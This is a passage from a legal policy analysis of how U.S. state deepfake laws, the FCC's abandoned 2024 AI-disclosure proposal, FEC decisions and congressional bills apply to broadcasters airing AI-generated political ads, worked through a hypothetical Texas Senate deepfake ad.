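| Minnesota, deepfake ban | Appeals court upheld refusal of a preliminary injunction, February 2026 | Nobody; the state can enforce the ban |
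| Montana, SB 25 | Probably unconstitutional; preliminary injunction, September 2026 | Dan Bartel and his political committee |

#### California

Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan," made a parody Kamala Harris ad with an AI version of her voice. AB 2839 banned digitally altered election content that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic and that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) found that the law discriminated in three ways.

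The law applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it had easier rules for some speakers, including broadcasters, than for others. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

The court accepted that California had a compelling interest, citing the robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their 2024 primary. But the state had not shown that milder measures would fail. Victims could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The legislature could have covered only lies about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. It could also have funded public education or relied on fact-checking.

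The labelling rules failed too. AB 2839 exempted labelled satire, but the required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen. The judge wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." He also found the law too vague. Whether a fake of a candidate calling for open borders hurts that candidate depends on who is watching, and at oral argument the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody.

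California's AB 2839 exempted labelled satire, and the court's main objections would apply even to a law with a better exemption. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* therefore oversimplifies when it attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to a failure to exempt satire.

The court counted California's lighter rules for broadcasters as evidence of speaker discrimination, but a state law that gives stations no special treatment conflicts with Section 315. An exemption limited to ads that federal law forbids stations to censor should be easier to defend than a general exemption for media companies, because the state has no choice about it. The court did not discuss this narrower exemption.

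California's AB 2355 requires political committees to label AI ads, and the case did not involve it. WashU Law's *Political Media* gives AB 2355 as an example of the usual disclosure approach. A separate ruling blocked AB 2655, a law about online platforms.

#### Hawaii

Judge Shanlyn Park reached a similar result in January, in a case brought by the satirical site Babylon Bee and by O'Brien, who shares its posts. Act 191 excused deceptive media only if it carried a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered an existing recording also had to cite the original.

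The state compared Act 191 to defamation and fraud laws. Park answered that those laws usually require actual harm, while Act 191 required only a risk of it. The state did not dispute that less restrictive measures existed, but said they would be less effective. Its own expert agreed that better media literacy would help voters spot deepfakes, and objected mainly to the expense. Park held that the First Amendment does not let a state restrict speech because doing so is cheaper.

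The argument that true speech can answer false speech is the least convincing one when applied to television ads. The experts disagreed about whether corrections can catch up with a deepfake, and Park found corrections a "viable" alternative partly because the state had the burden of proof. A correction posted under an online video doesn't reach people who saw the fake on television, and a fake that first airs the weekend before the vote leaves little time to reply.

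#### Montana

The Montana case began with campaign flyers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer, Bartel, is a former Republican legislator. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the committee altered photos of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's commissioner of political practices opened an investigation.

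SB 25 requires a disclaimer on AI content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or otherwise to deceive a voter. The day before a hearing in August, the commissioner conceded that the flyers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints. Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway, because she thought Bartel still had reason to fear enforcement. She agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

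Her order stops the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee. It cleared the way for ads they planned to run in legislative races that fall, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Everyone else in Montana remained subject to the law because Watters limited the order to comply with *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions protecting people who are not parties to the case.

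#### Minnesota

Minnesota prohibits unauthorized deepfakes intended to injure a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labeled. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked for a preliminary injunction against the law 16 months after it passed. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that she had standing to sue (Law360, *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case*, 2026). But it ruled that she had waited too long, which it thought undercut any claim of urgency (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

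The decision settled only whether Minnesota could enforce its deepfake ban while the lawsuit continued, though it has sometimes looked like a win for such bans. Petro and his coauthors thought the 2023 version of the law could in theory cover a broadcaster hired to air a deepfake ad. Minnesota amended the law in May 2024, so a station there should check the current text for a carrier exemption.

#### What a station can take from the rulings

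A station that was not a party to one of these cases should assume that the state can enforce its law. That is clearly right in Montana and Minnesota, and it is the cautious assumption in California, where the injunction covers only the named plaintiffs. Public Citizen lists Hawaii's law as struck down, and a prosecutor would be unlikely to win a conviction under it, but it is safest to ask a lawyer before relying on a court judgment in someone else's case.

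A station sued over a third-party deepfake could cite these rulings to argue that the statute is unconstitutional. They would help most against laws like the ones above, with vague tests of harm, oversized labels, or penalties only for negative ads. They would help much less against a law that covered only false voting dates, which both the California and Hawaii courts treated as a narrower alternative. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether any of these laws is constitutional.

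### The FCC's inquiry into state AI laws

In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency might use Section 253 of the Communications Act to preempt state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). That section lets the FCC preempt state and local rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications services, so it would not help a station with a deepfake ad.

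As part of a larger inquiry into local obstacles to building wired networks, the FCC then asked the public whether state AI laws might be "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting the provision of wireline telecommunications services." Some commenters wanted the FCC to declare state AI laws preempted. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). Their main objection, as summarized in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*, was that the FCC has no authority to do this.

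Comments on the FCC's preemption inquiry closed on December 17, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission closed consultation in inquiry on provisions concerning preemption* lists no later step, and there's no sign that the inquiry has produced a rule.

Even a broad rule under Section 253 would probably not affect state deepfake laws. Requiring a campaign to label a fake speech doesn't prevent anyone from offering telephone or internet service, and broadcasting is not a telecommunications service under the Act.

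A December 2025 executive order also asked the FCC to explore a national disclosure standard that would override state rules, according to Radio Ink's *AI Executive Order May Have FCC and States on Collision Course* (2025). The standard would be for AI models, so it would presumably bind the companies that build them and not the campaigns that use them. A year later, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about federal preemption of state AI laws at a December event, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

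For candidate ads, a station doesn't need any of these proposals to be adopted, because Section 315 has overridden conflicting state law since long before deepfakes existed.

### "King James" under Texas law

Ken Paxton's campaign released its fake James Talarico sermon in early September 2026. The election was on November 3, so the 30-day window in Texas law opened on October 4.

#### The campaign

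The campaign did not commit the Texas offense by publishing the video in September, because publication must fall within the 30 days. Leaving the video online in October is a less clear case, but it is probably not an offense either, because the statute punishes someone who "causes" a deepfake to be published in the window, and courts usually read criminal laws narrowly. Buying television time for the same video in October would be a new publication and would meet the timing requirement.

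Paxton's campaign has another defense that doesn't depend on the date. FOX 7 Austin reported that the law covers state races but not federal ones, and Paxton was running for the U.S. Senate. The offense refers only to "a candidate" and "an election," so any exclusion must come from elsewhere in Texas law or from federal law. If the report is right, the campaign could have aired the video the day before the vote without committing this offense.

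But if Paxton had been running for governor and his campaign had aired the video in mid-October, a prosecutor could easily have shown intent to injure Talarico or influence the result, since that is the purpose of an attack ad. If a consultant had made the video, the prosecutor would also have had to link its creation to the people who published it.

Texas's definition of a deepfake would cause more trouble. The video must appear to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality." Giving a speech is an action in the ordinary sense. But Hawaii's law referred to "speech or conduct," and a defense lawyer would argue that the Texas legislature could also have mentioned speech if it had meant to cover it. The definition also covers only video, so this provision would not prohibit a radio ad with a cloned voice.

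The campaign could also deny that it had the "intent to deceive" that the law requires. Some of the lines draw on things Talarico has said, and a jury might see mock scripture as ridicule. The law has no safe harbor for labelled videos, but a clear label would be good evidence that the campaign did not mean to fool anyone. An unlabelled ad with altered wording is easier to prosecute.

A conviction would then face a First Amendment challenge. Texas requires an intent to deceive, so its law is narrower than California's or Hawaii's. But it still singles out election speech, and a video meant to help a candidate is less likely to lead to prosecution. A Texas appeals court struck down a neighboring part of the same section in 2023, according to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024), though the ruling did not concern the deepfake offense.

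Talarico tried to strengthen the law in the 2025 session with *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have removed the 30-day window and covered people who have a deepfake made for them as well as those who make it. The bill failed, as did other Texas bills on election deepfakes that year. His bill would have made the September release date irrelevant, but a prosecutor would still have needed to show that the law applied to a Senate race.

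#### The station

A Corpus Christi station that aired "King James" would not commit the Texas offense on any date, because it did not create the video. The same would be true if Paxton were running for governor or if a super PAC had bought the time. The exception would be a station whose own production staff made the fake, because it would have both created and aired the video.

The station also couldn't cite the Texas law to refuse the campaign's ad in October, since only a federal crime could excuse a refusal. If Talarico's lawyers wrote to say the ad was illegal in Texas, the station could answer that their complaint was with the campaign.

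The same video could be treated differently across a state line. Stations in El Paso can reach viewers in Las Cruces, New Mexico, and New Mexico's exemption depends on a station having a disclosure policy and giving it to advertisers. Section 315 would protect an El Paso station that aired Paxton's own ad, even if it had no policy. If a super PAC supplied the fake, the station might need to have sent out its policy before the ad ran.

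## The federal proposal to label AI in political ads

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a single national notice for political ads that contain AI-generated material. Stations would have had to add the notice to both candidate and third-party ads. The proposal never became a rule.

Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who then chaired the FCC, circulated a draft of the proposal on May 22, according to the FCC (2024). The commissioners adopted the proposal (FCC 24-74) on July 10, in what the law firm Pillsbury described as a 3–2 vote along party lines. The vote only opened a rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and may then issue a final rule.

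### What stations would have had to do

If the rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024) had been in force when Ken Paxton's campaign offered "King James" to a Corpus Christi station, the station would have had to tell the campaign, when they agreed on the sale, that the station must announce any AI-generated content. It would also have had to ask whether the ad contained any. The station could have run the ad without a notice if the campaign said no, but if the campaign said yes, it would have had to air one immediately before or during the ad.

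A radio announcer would have read the FCC's wording at an understandable speed: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could have either had someone read the sentence aloud or shown it for at least four seconds in letters at least 4% as tall as the picture.

The station would then have put a similar sentence in its political file, the public online record of requests to buy political airtime. Stations must keep these records for at least two years, so a reporter or a rival campaign could have checked later which ads contained AI-generated content.

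The same steps would have applied to cable, satellite television and satellite radio operators for programming they control, and to US studios that send programs to foreign stations whose signals reach American audiences.

#### What counted as AI-generated

The FCC proposed to cover any picture or recording "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" if it showed how a person looked, spoke or behaved, or showed an event or situation. Its examples included human-sounding AI voices and human-looking AI actors. The definition does not mention deception, so it would cover an AI-generated wheat field as well as the fake James Talarico reciting scripture.

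#### Silence and tips

The FCC asked commenters how to handle difficult cases, such as a buyer who did not reply to a station's question. It suggested that asking might be enough, and asked whether the station should have to do so in writing.

Another question was what a station should do if a "credible third party" said an ad contained AI after the buyer had denied it or said nothing. The station might have had to ask the buyer again, add the notice, or both. The tip would often come from the opponent. If a station had to add the notice whenever Talarico's campaign complained, his campaign could get a warning put on a genuine Paxton ad. If the station only had to ask Paxton's campaign again, a campaign that had lied the first time could give the same false answer.

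#### Ads inside network programs

When a candidate buys time in a network program, the local station receives the program with the ad already in it and never deals with the campaign. The FCC suggested that stations could ask the network about each ad, or ask it once a year or once a season to report any that contained AI-generated content. It also recognized that a station might have no practical way to insert a notice into a network program, and it considered exempting stations in that position from the announcement and requiring only the entry in the political file. Under that exemption, viewers could have seen the same fake with a notice in a local commercial break and without one in a network break.

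### What the notice would have cost

The radio sentence has 14 words. At 150 words a minute it takes 5.6 seconds, which is 37% of a 15-second spot, 19% of a 30-second spot and 9% of a one-minute spot. At a hurried 180 words a minute it would still take 4.7 seconds.

If the notice ran before the ad, the station would lose that airtime. A two-minute break with four 30-second spots would run 5.6 seconds over if one spot needed a notice, so the station would have to shorten or drop something. If all four needed one, only three would fit, with 13 seconds left over. For a station that charges $200 for 30 seconds, each notice would use about $37 of airtime. The FCC treated this as a cost to stations and asked for estimates. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade association, argued that the rule would reduce either the usable time in each ad or the number of ads that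 fit in a break (2024).

A notice that ran during the ad would use up some of the candidate's time. Federal candidates on radio already have to give their name and the office they seek, and say that they approve the ad. "I'm Ken Paxton, candidate for U.S. Senate, and I approved this message" has 12 words, so that statement and the notice together would take about ten seconds of a thirty-second ad. An announcer would also have to talk over the candidate unless the campaign left a gap, and a station that requested one would be asking the candidate to change a protected ad.

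The notice would have been much less of a burden on television, because text over the picture takes up no airtime. The minimum text height, 4% of the picture, is about 43 lines on a 1,080-line high-definition screen, and the sentence would probably fill two rows at that size. Election rules already set the same minimum size and time for the printed approval statement in federal candidates' television ads, so campaigns knew how to meet them. Reading the 13 words in the minimum four seconds takes a speed of 195 words a minute, a little slower than most adults read silently. Viewers who spotted the text at once could finish it, but those watching the candidate's face might not.

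### Whether the FCC had the power

The FCC relied mainly on Section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules that the public interest requires to carry out the Act. It had used that section before to adopt rules on station contests. FIRE responded by citing a 2002 case in which the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC rule requiring narration of television programs for blind viewers. The court held that Section 303(r) does not let the FCC act in the public interest unless Congress has given it power over the subject in another provision. That holding is a serious problem for a rule about what an ad must say, especially now that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

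Section 303(r) does not cover cable operators, so the FCC looked to Section 315 for authority over them. Section 315 lets the FCC make rules to carry out that section's provisions, but those provisions give programming rights only to candidates. The FCC asked whether it could therefore require on-air notices only for candidate ads. Its most specific authority was thus over candidate ads, which stations may not censor, and it had much less over super PAC ads, which stations may refuse.

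The State Broadcasters Associations (2024) also argued that the FCC lacked authority. So did Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, before he became the FCC's chairman. He reasonably objected that the FCC's reliance on its 1960 policy statement against deceptive advertising had no natural limit. If the FCC could require a notice whenever viewers might be misled, he argued, it would have no reason to stop at AI, political ads, or disclosure.

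Carr also argued that Congress had put the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, in sole charge of disclosures in political ads. He cited a 1988 decision that stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimer rules on mail soliciting political contributions. FEC chairman Sean Cooksey had warned the FCC in June 2024 that its plan would invade the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction, but FEC vice chair Ellen Weintraub thought the two agencies could complement each other.

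Weintraub's view seems better. The FEC has no authority over races for governor or state legislature, which the FCC's notice would have covered. The FCC has also long enforced its own rules on identifying the sponsors of political ads. Congress had not given the FCC the power it needed, which was a bigger problem for the proposal than any overlap with the FEC.

#### Is a required notice censorship?

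Carr thought the FCC had not explained how it could punish a station for airing a candidate's ad without a notice when the station had to air the ad. He also did not see how the Act would allow stations to turn away candidates who would not say whether they had used AI. But the proposal did not tell stations to turn anyone away. The station would add the notice itself, and might meet its duty just by asking whether the ad used AI.

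NAB and FIRE also raised an objection that is harder to answer, that adding the notice would itself be censorship. FIRE relied partly on the FCC's *Leary* ruling against indirect interference with candidate ads. According to FIRE, the FCC tentatively concluded in a footnote that "content neutral disclaimers" were consistent with the section, citing a 1990 staff ruling against a radio company in Arkansas. FIRE replied that this ruling let stations use disclaimers only if they put them on all candidate ads, because a selective disclaimer could denigrate a candidate. The proposed notice would be selective, since it would appear only on ads containing AI.

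The FCC could have answered that the no-censorship rule exists to take discretion away from stations. Under the proposal, a station would ask every buyer the same question and use the same disclosure sentence whenever the answer was yes, so it would have little chance to favor some buyers over others.

But a required notice would still pressure candidates to change their ads, as the indemnity agreement in *Leary* did, even if the station had no choice about airing the notice. The FCC's argument was plausible, but stations would have had to rely on it before any court had accepted it. Congress could remove the doubt by amending Section 315.

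#### The First Amendment

The FCC tentatively concluded that the notice would survive any level of First Amendment review. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-based rules for broadcasters, so a rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The FCC argued that voters needed the information, that the notice would not stop anyone from speaking, and that disclosure restricts speech less than a ban would.

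FIRE replied that the government would be compelling speech to address a conjectural problem. NAB thought the FCC had tried to avoid First Amendment problems by regulating the technology instead of the deception. NAB considered the rule still content-based, and a worse fit for the FCC's goal.

NAB's stronger argument is about the fit between the rule and its purpose. Labeling an ad because it contains an AI-generated wheat field does little to protect anyone from a forged speech. The rulings against California's and Hawaii's deepfake laws also make the FCC look overconfident, though the comparison is imperfect. Neither case concerned a broadcaster, and Hawaii's disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, while the FCC's could disappear after four seconds.

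### Whether viewers would have learned anything

The FCC's definition, read literally, covers almost any modern ad, because a phone's camera generates video with computational technology and the video depicts an event. Carr predicted that partisans would file complaints about cropped images and enhanced voices. NAB gave examples of ads that used AI to smooth a crease in a candidate's suit or remove the noise of a passing truck.

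The FCC called its definition "straightforward and simple to apply". It presumably meant "generated" to exclude real footage that software had touched up, and it could have said so in a final rule. Otherwise, a campaign's lawyer would have had to guess whether such footage counted. Carr expected lawyers to recommend a notice on every ad to be safe. If every ad carried one, viewers would learn nothing from the notice on "King James".

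NAB argued that the use of AI matters to voters only when it produces a deepfake, and is otherwise no more important than the choice of camera lens. It also thought people would take any mandatory warning as a sign of danger, so the notice could make an honest ad look dishonest. But if the notice applied only to deceptive ads, someone would have to decide which ads deceive. A campaign that thought a mock sermon fairly summarized its opponent's views could say in good faith that its ad wasn't deceptive. Asking whether an ad contains AI-generated footage or audio of a real person would be narrower than the FCC's question and still mostly factual.

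#### Relying on the buyer

Only the buyer would know how the ad was made, and the FCC has no authority over buyers. NAB complained that a campaign could deny using AI, or ignore the question, and face no consequence from the FCC. The FCC could not easily have required stations to investigate. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that made stations check whether foreign governments were behind the programming they were paid to air, because the statute required stations to ask but not to investigate.

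Campaigns rarely volunteer this information. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed 505 randomly chosen posts on X that detection software had flagged as containing an AI image, and found no disclosure on any. This is limited evidence of how a campaign would answer a station's direct question, because the software makes mistakes and state laws would not have required a label on most such images. A false written answer would also be riskier than silence, since the opponent could publicize it.

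#### The same ad online

The same video could have run with a notice on television and without one on YouTube, because the FCC has no authority over online platforms. Carr asked whether viewers would conclude that an online ad must be real because it carried no government warning.

Research on fact-checking offers some evidence for this worry. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had none. An AI notice is not a fact-check, so the effect could be weaker. But many people both watch television and use social media, so they could easily see the same video in both places.

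NAB also feared that advertisers would move their money online to avoid the notice. It said in 2024 that there were few if any examples of deepfake political ads on broadcast stations. That argument is weaker now because the Wesleyan Media Project has since counted many AI ads, though some ran only online.

#### The case for the notice

Rosenworcel argued that if a campaign used AI to make an ad, "the public has a right to know" (quoted in TV Technology, *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*). The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, said broadcasters already had compliance systems for political ads and could easily adapt them. Its argument is convincing for the question to the buyer and the entry in the political file, which would add a line or two to paperwork that stations already handle. It is less convincing for the radio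 announcement, which takes up airtime.

The FCC also wanted one requirement for all stations, because state laws varied and some exempted broadcasters. It counted 11 states with such laws when it made the proposal, and there are now 31. NAB thought a federal notice would make it harder to comply with state laws. A super PAC ad containing a deepfake might have needed both the state's disclosure wording and the FCC's.

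Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, opposed the rule and noted that the FCC itself had praised AI as a way for small campaigns to reach more voters. A notice that made viewers distrust the sponsor would do the most harm to the campaigns that use AI most. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that detectable AI content was about 20% lower for incumbents' campaigns than for challengers'. The difference is small in absolute terms, 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it suggests that a broad notice would burden challengers somewhat more.

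### What experiments have found about labels

The debate over the FCC's proposal relied heavily on guesses about how viewers would react. Several experiments have since tested AI labels, though mostly on material other than broadcast ads.

The study closest to an attack ad is *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), by the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky. In three online experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake. The warnings did not stop people from relying on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The video influenced even those who said they believed the warning.

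The samples were small, and voters presumably know more about a Senate nominee than the participants knew about the person in the video. Still, a forged confession is very similar to what the worst candidate deepfakes contain. The result suggests that a deceptive ad would still do much of its damage even if a notice ran before it.

A larger study, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), was more encouraging. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two survey experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI-generated images. They compared labels that explained how an image was made with labels that warned it might mislead. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims the images supported. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated tended to have little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. The FCC's sentence is that kind of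 label. It would probably make some viewers more skeptical, but it does not tell them that the speech they are about to hear never took place.

Labels seem to matter less when the AI has not faked anything. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. These results are little evidence about labels on deepfakes, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a recording of a speech is only evidence if the speech happened. The study suggests that a notice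 on an ad with an AI-written script would use up airtime and have little effect.

#### Blame for the sponsor

In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024), researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates. Some ads carried the disclaimer that Michigan requires, which says the ad depicts speech or conduct that did not occur. Others carried Florida's, which, much like the FCC's proposed sentence, says the ad was created in whole or in part with generative AI. Viewers rated the candidate who ran the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing when it carried a disclaimer.

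If real voters react the same way, the notice might do more to deter deepfakes than to correct them, because a campaign would hesitate to run an attack that hurts its own candidate. Supporters of labels would welcome that deterrence, but it also strengthens the censorship objection.

#### Doubt about true material

Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", and arose largely because people assumed that AI had written the whole article.

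This supports NAB and FIRE's argument about the proposal's breadth. Viewers might make the same mistake with the FCC's phrase "in whole or in part" and take an ad with one AI-edited background for an ad that AI invented. However, the finding concerned headlines, and nobody seems to have tested the FCC's exact sentence on a thirty-second television ad. The research supports a specific notice on actual fakes more than a general notice on any ad made with AI.

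### The docket since 2024

Carr had warned that the FCC could not finish before early voting began, and it did not. Comments were originally due September 4 and replies September 19, but the Media Bureau postponed both deadlines in *Comment and Reply Comment Dates Extended for Artificial Intelligence Disclosure NPRM* (2024). NAB and FIRE filed on September 19, less than seven weeks before the election.

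Rosenworcel left the FCC in January 2025, and President Trump made Carr chairman. The FCC has taken no known step toward a final rule since then. On January 30, 2026, the FCC terminated more than 2,000 dormant proceedings, according to PolicyRisk's *Termination of Dormant Proceedings* (2026), and this one, docket 24-211, may have been among them. Either way, no FCC rule requires a station to ask a campaign about AI or to announce the answer.

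In autumn 2026 the FCC was considering loosening, rather than tightening, its rules for political phone calls. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, had petitioned on August 31 for a waiver that would let political groups make unsolicited calls to cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group said this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, opposed it. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported on October 20, two weeks before the election, that an FCC spokesperson had said the agency had no plans to issue an order.

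The petition does not affect broadcast ads, but a commission that is considering fewer limits on AI voices in political calls seems unlikely to revive the proposed notice about AI in political commercials. State law covers some of these calls. Louisiana, for example, requires a warning on certain campaign calls that use artificial versions of public figures' voices, the Kansas Press Association reported.

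### The Federal Election Commission's decision

Carr and FIRE both objected that the FCC was acting while the FEC was still considering the issue. Public Citizen had petitioned the FEC in July 2023 to clarify in its rules that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. The ban prohibits federal candidates from pretending to speak for their rivals.

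In August 2024 Cooksey told Axios (2024) that the FEC would not propose any AI rules that year, and he moved to close the petition. On September 19, the day NAB and FIRE filed their comments with the FCC, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking. It issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

The interpretation does not require a label, and it leaves open which deepfakes count as fraudulent misrepresentation. The clearest case would be a campaign that forged a message and presented it as the opponent's own. The FEC's decision also did nothing about state and local races, or about super PACs that act independently of a candidate.

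Carr's argument that the FCC should leave the matter to the FEC therefore became much weaker within weeks. The FEC's inaction gave the FCC no new power, but it meant neither agency would require a label.

### Bills in Congress

Rep. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, introduced the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act in October 2026. Targeted News Service, which carried her October 21 press release, described it as a national label requirement. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, simulated or altered video or audio of candidates would have to carry an "AI Disclaimer" statement or a symbol containing the letters "AI", like the copyright symbol.

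A symbol would solve most of the airtime problem on television because it could sit in a corner of the picture. It would not work on radio, but the bill's spoken alternative would still be much shorter than the FCC's 14 words if the announcer only had to say "AI Disclaimer." Viewers would have to learn what the symbol meant, though, and could easily miss a small mark. Limiting labels to altered footage or audio of candidates also avoids much of the FCC's problem with breadth, since a computer-generated wheat field would not need one.

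Brown had introduced an earlier version in 2024. Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception* described that bill as covering federal, state and local elections, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The bill would also have prohibited using AI to deprive or defraud people of their right to vote. It had 46 original cosponsors but did not pass.

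Other members of Congress introduced narrower or broader bills in 2026. The *AI Transparency in Elections Act*, introduced on July 23 by Rep. Joseph Morelle and four other members, would amend federal campaign finance law to require a statement in political ads that contain any images, audio or video produced by generative AI. The requirement would apply regardless of whom the ad depicts, so it could cover a harmless AI-generated background, depending on how strictly the bill's limit to content "substantially generated" by AI is interpreted.

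Four days later Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would prohibit fraud instead of requiring a label. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), it would ban using AI-generated content to fraudulently misrepresent candidates or committees and would write recommendations from the FEC into law.

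Two bills would regulate AI content in general. Under the AI Labeling Act, companies that offer generative AI would have to put a visible notice on whatever their software produces, along with a machine-readable record of which system made it and when, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act would set technical standards and require disclosure when AI creates or changes audio or video, according to the Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI* (2026).

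A label attached by the AI company would reach a station even if the campaign didn't disclose that it had used AI. But a campaign could crop out a visible label or use software from a company that ignored the law. The station might then have no sign that the ad was fake.

Requiring the campaign or the AI company to label ads would avoid much of the dispute over the FCC's proposal, because stations would not have to alter or judge candidate ads. It would not by itself let a station refuse a candidate ad that arrived without the label, because Section 315(a) would still apply unless Congress amended it or made it a crime for the station to air the unlabelled ad.

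## Answering a complaint that an ad is fabricated

When a local television station airs a fake of a candidate, the candidate's lawyer will usually send the station a cease-and-desist letter listing what is false in the ad, demanding that the station stop airing it, and threatening to sue. Stations get such letters in every contested election, mostly about ordinary claims concerning votes or money. The station should check the order form to see who bought the time before it reviews the video, because it must refuse the demand if a candidate bought the time and may want to grant it if a super PAC did.

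### If a candidate bought the time

The station has to keep the ad on the air. Section 315(a) has no exception for ads that draw complaints, and broadcaster immunity doesn't depend on what the station knows, so even a letter proving the ad is forged doesn't change the station's duty or its legal risk. Taking the ad down for two days while a lawyer reads the letter would still count as refusing to air it.

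The FCC treated WPAM's warning to a candidate's committee about a lawsuit as censorship. A station that forwards a rival's legal threat to the campaign that made the ad and asks for a response could appear to be applying the same pressure. There seems to be no ruling on this, and the station can avoid the question by telling the rival's lawyers to write to the sponsor themselves.

A good reply is short. In it, the station explains that federal law forbids it to drop the ad, names the committee that bought the time, and says how to buy time in response.

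Buying time is the quickest remedy, but under the equal opportunities rule only a rival for the same office can claim it, and only to match spots aired in the previous seven days. If James Talarico's lawyers spent two weeks arguing that a station should remove "King James", his campaign would lose the right to match the first week of airings. He would also have to pay for the time, so the rule does little for a candidate without money. A private person depicted in the ad has no claim to airtime.

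The person depicted can also sue the sponsor or file a complaint under state law, and the newsroom can report that the footage is fake. The sponsor can withdraw the ad at any time, so public pressure on the candidate may be the only way to get a protected ad off the air before the vote.

Public criticism got an ad pulled at least once in 2026, in a case that apparently had nothing to do with AI. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, ran an attack ad featuring the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton. By October 22, Republicans were divided over whether to condemn it (St. George, 2026, *Republicans split over condemning controversial Ramaswamy ad targeting Amy Acton*). On October 30, Scripps News' *Ramaswamy pulls controversial ad featuring opponent Acton's estranged mother* (2026) reported that he had ended it after criticism from both parties and community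 leaders. Criticism from his own side probably mattered most. Even so, getting the ad pulled took at least eight days, and Ohioans had already been voting early for weeks.

### If anyone else bought the time

Broadcaster immunity does not cover third-party ads, so a station can be liable for their content. A candidate who sues must show that the ad contained a false statement of fact that damaged his or her reputation. The candidate must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Under *Sullivan*, actual malice means knowing or reckless falsehood, not ill will. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness is not enough.

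#### What the letter changes

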